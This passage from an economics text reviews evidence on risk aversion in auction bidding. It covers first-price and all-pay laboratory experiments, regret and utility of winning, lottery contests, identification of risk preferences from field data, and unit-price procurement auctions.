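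To illustrate this objection, suppose four bidders have values v drawn uniformly between $0 and $10, and three of them bid 0.857v, as CRRA predicts for r = 1/2. The fourth bidder is risk-neutral and would maximize expected profit by bidding 0.75v. Bidding 0.857v instead would reduce that bidder's expected profit by about 1.5 cents when their value is $5 and 25 cents when it is $10. The average loss is 5 cents per auction, which a person could easily fail to notice.

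In their 1992 reply to Harrison and to a related critique by John Kagel and Alvin Roth, Cox and colleagues point out that Harrison used median bids, which have little chance of winning, so any error in them appears to cost little. They also give dollar figures for whole experiments. In one series, risk-neutral bidding would have earned an average of $48.42 per experiment, but actual profits were $22.48. In an experiment with higher stakes, the figures were $119.28 and $42.30.

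These totals appear to show what a group would have earned if everyone had bid less, which overstates what any one person lost by bidding high. In the four-bidder example, the group's combined profit falls from $2.00 to $1.14 per auction when everyone bids 0.857v, a loss of 21 cents per person. A person who switched to the best bid while the others kept bidding 0.857v would recover only 5 cents of that loss.

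The payoff experiments are a stronger reply. If people bid high because mistakes lost them little money, multiplying the stakes by 20 should have brought bids down. Small losses also cannot explain why people bid too high rather than too low. Against three risk-neutral rivals, bidding 0.85v reduces expected profit by about 13% for most values of v, while bidding 0.65v reduces it by only 9%. Careless bidders should therefore bid too low at least as often as too high.

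Another problem, raised by Kagel and Roth, is that many people still bid above the risk-neutral level when experimenters pay them in lottery tickets for a fixed prize instead of cash. Expected utility is linear in the number of tickets, so every expected-utility maximiser should bid as if risk neutral. Cox and colleagues found that half of their inexperienced bidders did not differ significantly from risk neutrality under this procedure, more than twice the share with cash, but the effect did not last when they retested most of the same people. They blame the procedure, because people may not treat a lottery over lottery tickets as expected utility requires. But the risk-aversion account of first-price bidding also relies on expected utility, so this defence narrows the settings in which that account applies.

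### Other motives that produce the same bids

People also bid above their values in second-price auctions, where risk aversion gives them no reason to do so. Cox and colleagues accept this and do not attribute all high bids to risk aversion. Their 1988 paper adds two motives to CRRA: a utility of winning, worth w in money, and a minimum profit t that makes winning worthwhile. If rivals bid fixed shares of uniform values, the best bid is

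b = (n−1)(v + w − t)/(n−r),

or zero if v + w − t is negative. The extra terms move the whole line up or down, which could explain the intercepts. To test this, they had people bid against computerised rivals and added a lump sum to the winner's payment or deducted one. In 35 of 45 cases, the intercept moved as predicted. The test shows that people respond to a cash bonus for winning, but it does not show how much they value winning when there is no bonus.

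Regret can mimic risk aversion exactly. Suppose a bidder cares only about average money, but after losing at a price below their value they feel regret equal to ρ times the gain they missed. A slightly higher bid then secures the gain and avoids the regret, so the equilibrium condition becomes

b' = (1 + ρ)·(G'/G)·(v − b).

This is the CRRA equation with r = ρ/(1 + ρ). A bidder with ρ = 1 therefore bids like one with square-root utility, and researchers could not tell the two apart with any amount of bidding data from a standard first-price auction.

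Filiz and Ozbay (2006), in *Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, separated regret from risk aversion by varying what bidders expected to learn after the auction. Some knew they would see the winning bid if they lost, some knew they would see the second-highest bid if they won, and others expected neither. The first group anticipated regret and bid significantly above the risk-neutral level. A utility function over money cannot explain this effect, because the feedback did not change anyone's earnings. The result does not rule out risk aversion as another cause of the high bids.

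Bidders may also bid more because they underweight their chances of winning, as in dual utility theory. Dorsey and Razzolini (2003) studied this in *Explaining Overbidding in First Price Auctions Using Controlled Lotteries* by pairing each auction with a lottery that offered the same chances and payoffs.

### Measuring risk aversion outside the auction

Several motives lead to the same bids, so estimating r from bids and then using it to explain those bids proves little. A better test measures each person's attitude to risk in a separate task. Cox and colleagues cite a 1988 study by W. V. Harlow that compared five measures: bids above the risk-neutral level, choices between gambles, two psychological questionnaires and a biochemical blood test. All were positively and significantly correlated.

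Later evidence was less favourable to risk aversion. In *A Direct Test of Risk Aversion and Regret in First Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok (2009) list several experiments in other auctions and similar settings whose results conflict with it. They warn that risk aversion may have very little effect even though it fits first-price bids well. *First Price Auctions, Lotteries, And Risk Preferences Across Institutions* also notes that recent experiments cast doubt on whether people who are risk averse in one setting are risk averse in another.

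Füllbrunn, Janssen and Weitzel (2019), in *Risk Aversion and Overbidding in First Price Sealed Bid Auctions*, found that more risk-averse groups of bidders overbid more. They ranked students by measured risk attitude and divided them in that order into groups of four, so that each group's members had similar attitudes. Every group bid in 50 auctions with the same random draws of values, so luck could not explain differences in bids between groups. In the first 25 auctions, students learned only whether they had won. In the other 25, they also saw the winning bid, which allowed losers to feel regret.

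This supports the theory's prediction about which groups bid more. It doesn't show how much of the total gap risk aversion explains, since something else could raise everyone's bids by a similar amount.

Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022), in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*, designed a test in which risk aversion and misjudged probabilities have opposite effects. They recruited 208 people online. Each person bid against a computer that drew its bid at random between 100 and a known ceiling. Each person faced a ceiling of 300 and a higher one of 400 or 500, with the same six values between 226 and 500.

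A risk-neutral person bids halfway between 100 and their value. That bid is never above 300, so the ceiling makes no difference. A risk-averse person with a high value would like to bid more than 300. For example, with r = 1/2 and a value of 500, their best bid is 367 under the higher ceilings. When the ceiling is 300, they can win for certain by bidding 300.

Haruvy and colleagues compare this with a common theory of probability weighting, in which people overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. At some values, a bidder who does this bids less when the ceiling is higher. The table gives the average shares across the six values, calculated from their results.

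| Pair of bids | Share of pairs | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| Same bid under both ceilings | 30% | Risk neutrality |
| About 300 under the low ceiling, more under the high one | 11% | Risk aversion |
| Lower bid under the high ceiling, no more than about 300 under the low one | 17% | Probability weighting |
| Less than 300 under the low ceiling, more under the high one | 39% | Neither theory |
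| More than 300 under the low ceiling | 4% | Neither theory |

Moderate risk aversion can show up only at high values, so the 11% understates how common it is. At a value of 500, 30% of pairs fit that pattern. Even so, Haruvy and colleagues could not explain many people's bids with either theory. They classified each person, allowing up to two violations in six pairs, and 102 of the 208 fitted neither theory and did not bid the same amount under both ceilings. Most of the 102 still bid more at higher values, so they were not choosing at random. The low ceiling may have anchored their bids and pulled them down.

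Haruvy and colleagues also measured risk aversion through ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. People who more often chose the safer lottery bid higher relative to the risk-neutral level, as in Füllbrunn and colleagues' experiment. But the lottery choices did not reliably predict who would show the pattern that identifies risk aversion. The stakes were also low. Since 100 points were worth 10 cents, someone with a value of 500 who won with a bid of 300 gained 20 cents. An expected-utility maximiser with ordinary wealth would be practically risk neutral over such an amount.

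These experiments suggest that people who are more cautious in other settings bid more in first-price auctions. The value of r that best fits the bids is less informative, because it can also reflect regret, a desire to win and misjudged odds. In the experiments on uncertain values, risk lowered bids, which supports a role for risk preferences without relying on that estimate.

### All-pay auctions in the laboratory

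In all-pay auctions with private values, risk aversion should lower low bids and raise high ones. According to Bichler and colleagues, laboratory bids follow this pattern. Hyndman, Ozbay and Sujarittanonta, in *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents*, similarly report that in earlier experiments only people with higher private values tended to overbid.

Theory predicts that effort rises smoothly with ability. In the experiment reported in *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations* (Müller and Schotter 2010), average effort was consistent with this, but individuals split more sharply, with low-ability people exerting little or no effort and high-ability people trying too hard. Müller and Schotter explain this split by loss aversion. Smooth concave utility alone does not predict that people will suddenly stop trying below some level of ability, because the symmetric equilibrium rule is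 continuous.

Revenue is harder to explain. Noussair and Silver (2006) compared six-bidder all-pay auctions with similar first-price auctions in *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*. The all-pay auctions earned significantly more than both the risk-neutral prediction and the first-price auctions, although bids moved closer to equilibrium over time.

Risk aversion predicts the opposite. With six bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], first-price and all-pay auctions both earn expected revenue of 0.714 under risk neutrality. Under CARA with α = 1, first-price revenue rises to about 0.721, while all-pay revenue falls to about 0.63. In the all-pay auction, bidders with high values bid more, but not by enough to offset the lower bids of everyone else. Risk aversion can therefore explain the shape of the bidding rule in Noussair and Silver's setting but not the average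 level of bids.

Experimental results differ more obviously from the theory when everyone knows the value of the prize. Identical risk-averse bidders should together spend less than the prize is worth, but total spending in experiments often exceeds that value, especially in early rounds. Very high and very low bids are also more common than intermediate ones, whereas two risk-neutral bidders would choose every bid up to the value of the prize with equal probability.

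Kirchkamp and Mill tested whether spite, a desire to see others earn less, explains high bids better than risk aversion. They used a second-price all-pay auction, in which losers pay their own bids and the winner pays the second-highest bid. This gives spiteful bidders a reason to bid more, because a higher losing bid makes the winner pay more. Spite and risk aversion lead to different equilibrium bids in this format, and spite explained the observed bids better. The bids were also consistent with a separate measure of each person's spitefulness.

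### Lottery contests in the laboratory

Roman Sheremeta's 2013 survey of 30 contest experiments, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found that people usually spend more than the risk-neutral equilibrium, by a median of 72%. Risk aversion predicts the opposite for lottery contests if contestants are also prudent. By the prudence theorem, identical contestants who are both risk-averse and prudent should spend less than risk-neutral ones.

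For two contestants and a prize of R, an excess of 72% means each spends 0.43R instead of 0.25R. CARA utility and its risk-loving counterpart both predict spending below 0.25R, so neither can explain this.

Risk aversion still helps to explain why some people spend less than others. In *Risk Aversion and Rent-Seeking* (1991), Edward Millner and Michael Pratt published an experiment together with their theoretical result. They measured risk aversion separately and found that more risk-averse people spent less in the contest, as predicted for prudent contestants. But because risk aversion reduces their spending, it cannot also explain why people on average spend too much.

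A utility of winning could explain why people spend more than the equilibrium amount. If winning is worth an extra w on top of the cash prize R, the two-player equilibrium effort rises from R/4 to (R + w)/4, so an excess of 72% requires w to be 0.72R. In a 2010 experiment, Sheremeta offered people a contest with a prize of zero, and about 40% of them still spent money on it. They could gain only the win itself, although some may have been confused.

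### Can one theory fit all three?

The table compares the average deviations from risk neutrality with the predictions of three simple theories. The predictions assume that bidders are alike and, in the auctions, have uniformly distributed values. The third theory is dual utility with g(p) = p².

| | First-price bids | All-pay bids, private values | All-pay revenue, six bidders | Effort, two-player lottery contest |
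|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Higher | Lower at low values, higher at high values | Higher | Higher |
| Risk aversion with prudence | Higher | Lower at low values, higher at high values | Lower | Lower |
| Utility of winning | Higher | Higher at all values | Higher | Higher |
| Dual utility | Higher | Lower at low values, higher at high values | Lower | Unchanged |

No row in the table matches all four observations. Risk aversion and dual utility explain why people with low values give up in all-pay auctions, but not why total spending is high. Utility from winning explains the high spending, but not why some people give up.

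Combining motives can explain the direction of the effects, but the motives may have to be implausibly strong. Suppose a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, which would help explain the dropouts in all-pay auctions. If winning is also worth an extra w on top of the cash prize R, each of two contestants in a lottery contest spends (R + w)/5. For spending to reach 0.43R, w would have to be 1.15R, more than the cash prize. Someone who valued winning that much should also bid far above their value for the item in a second-price auction.

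Bidders also differ, so average behaviour may reflect a mixture of types. Cox and colleagues' most general model allows for this, but they admit it is "consistent with too much data". Without independent measures of each motive, a theory flexible enough to fit all three formats will predict little.

### What field bids do not reveal

Outside the laboratory, an economist sees bids but not values. Suppose all bidders have the same CRRA utility, and let H be the distribution of bids and h its density. As in the model with private risk aversion, a bidder who chooses b must have the value

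v = b + (1−r)·H(b) / [(n−1)·h(b)].

For a risk-neutral bidder, everything on the right-hand side of the equation comes from observed bids, so we can calculate the bidder's value from each bid, but when r is unknown, each bid is compatible with many values.

For example, suppose two bidders submit bids that are uniform on [0, 1/2]. Then H(b)/h(b) = b, and the formula becomes v = (2−r)b. If r = 0, values are twice the bids and so uniform on [0, 1]. If r = 1/2, values are 1.5 times the bids and so uniform on [0, 0.75]. The bids are identical in both cases, so data from more auctions of the same kind would not distinguish them.

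The two cases give different advice to the seller:

| | r = 0 | r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 1 | 0.75 |
| Current first-price revenue | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Revenue after a switch to a second-price auction | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Best reserve in a first-price auction, if the seller has no use for the item | 0.50 | 0.28 |

If the bidders are risk averse, the switch costs the seller a quarter of the revenue, and an economist who assumed risk neutrality would set the reserve price much too high.

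This result extends beyond uniform bids. If the value formula rises with b when r = 0, it also rises for every r between 0 and 1, so any set of bids that risk neutrality can explain is also compatible with every such r. As Pease and Whitmeyer put it, separating values from preferences requires additional variation, for example across auction formats or in bidders' decisions to enter.

### Variation that identifies risk aversion

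Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong (2009) prove in *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions* that an economist can recover the whole utility function if the number of bidders varies while the distribution of values stays the same.

The two explanations predict the same bids in the two-bidder example, but they predict different bids when the same kind of item sells in auctions with three bidders. With three bidders, the top bid is 2/3 if r = 0 and the highest value is 1, and 0.6 if r = 1/2 and the highest value is 0.75.

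More generally, write b₂ and b₃ for the bids that a person with a given value makes against one rival and against two. These bids occupy the same position in their respective distributions, with a share q of bids below them. Both must imply the same value, so

b₂ + (1−r)·q/h₂(b₂) = b₃ + (1−r)·q/[2h₃(b₃)],

where h₂ and h₃ are the densities of bids. The only unknown is r. At the top of the distributions, bids of 0.5 and 0.6 give 1 − r = 0.1/(0.5 − 0.3) = 1/2.

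The method depends heavily on values not changing with the number of bidders. If better items attract more bidders, part of the rise in bids comes from higher values. In the example with r = 1/2, suppose values in three-bidder auctions are 11% higher. The top bid is then 2/3 instead of 0.6, and the formula gives r = 0, so the risk-averse bidders look risk neutral. An economist therefore needs auctions where the number of bidders varies for reasons unrelated to the items' values.

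Sandra Campo and colleagues (2011), in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk-Averse Bidders*, use differences between the items instead. They choose a family of utility functions, such as CRRA. The two-bidder example shows that this is not enough, so they also restrict how one point in the distribution of values, such as the median or the maximum, varies with an item's observed characteristics. For example, if that point were the same for two kinds of item whose bids differed, the value formula would give two equations for two unknowns, r and the value at that point. The estimate of r is only as reliable as this restriction, which researchers cannot fully test using the bids.

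*Estimating Risk Aversion from Ascending and Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Jingfeng Lu and Isabelle Perrigne, 2008) combines data from the two formats, both of which the US Forest Service has used to sell timber. In an ascending auction, a bidder with a known private value stays in until the price reaches it, whatever their attitude to risk. Researchers can therefore infer the distribution of values from the ascending prices, and then the utility function from the sealed bids. In the two-bidder example, an average ascending price of 0.333 would imply r = 0, and an average of 0.25 would imply r = 1/2.

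The utility functions that Lu and Perrigne estimated are concave, which indicates that timber bidders are risk averse. Their method did not have to assume CRRA, and CRRA captures only part of the estimated curvature, which is evidence that the standard power function is an approximation. The method assumes that the ascending and sealed-bid auctions sold comparable tracts. If officials tended to use sealed bids for more valuable timber, the higher bids would look like risk aversion. The method also assumes that bidders know their own values, although a tract's timber may turn out to be worth more or less than expected.

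Pease and Whitmeyer note that field studies commonly find substantial curvature in bidders' utility. These estimates are stronger evidence of risk aversion than a good fit to bids from a single format, but regretful or spiteful bidders might still appear risk averse. For instance, with the loser regret described earlier, the method that uses the number of bidders would again give r = ρ/(1 + ρ).

### Risk in infrastructure contracts

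Procurement contracts offer another source of variation, because a single bid may contain dozens of prices. Valentin Bolotnyy and Shoshana Vasserman (2023), in *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, study bridge maintenance contracts in Massachusetts. Each firm offers a unit price for every item the job requires, such as concrete or traffic cones. The state multiplies these prices by its estimates of the quantities and chooses the firm with the lowest total. It then pays the winner for the quantities actually used.

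A firm that expects the job to need more concrete than the state has estimated can raise its price for concrete and lower its other prices to keep its total bid the same. Its chance of winning does not change, but it expects to be paid more. A risk-neutral firm would do this as far as the rules allowed, but a risk-averse firm would hold back, because a large profit margin on an item of uncertain quantity makes its total profit uncertain. Researchers can therefore use the way firms spread their prices across safe and risky items to infer their risk aversion separately from their overall costs.

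Bolotnyy and Vasserman assume CARA utility and normally distributed errors in the quantity estimates. A firm then values a contract at its average profit minus α/2 times the variance. They can therefore calculate the best set of prices for any given total, and then study competition over the total.

Unit prices also insure the firm. Suppose a job needs 1,000 units of an item on average, with a standard deviation of 200, and each unit costs the firm $100. Under a fixed payment for the whole job, the firm bears all the cost risk, and its profit has a standard deviation of $20,000. With α = 0.00002 per dollar, the risk premium is $4,000. If the state instead pays $120 for each unit used, each unit more or less changes the firm's profit by only $20. The standard deviation of profit falls to $4,000 and the risk premium to $160.

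Bolotnyy and Vasserman use their estimates to simulate other ways of awarding the contracts. They find that the existing auctions save the state a substantial amount compared with auctions for a fixed total payment, because firms that had to bear the risk would charge for it. A policymaker who saw only the uneven unit prices might conclude that firms were exploiting the state's errors and switch to fixed payments, which would raise costs. The estimated size of the saving depends on the assumption of CARA, under which a small contractor and a large one with the same α require the same compensation for the same risk.
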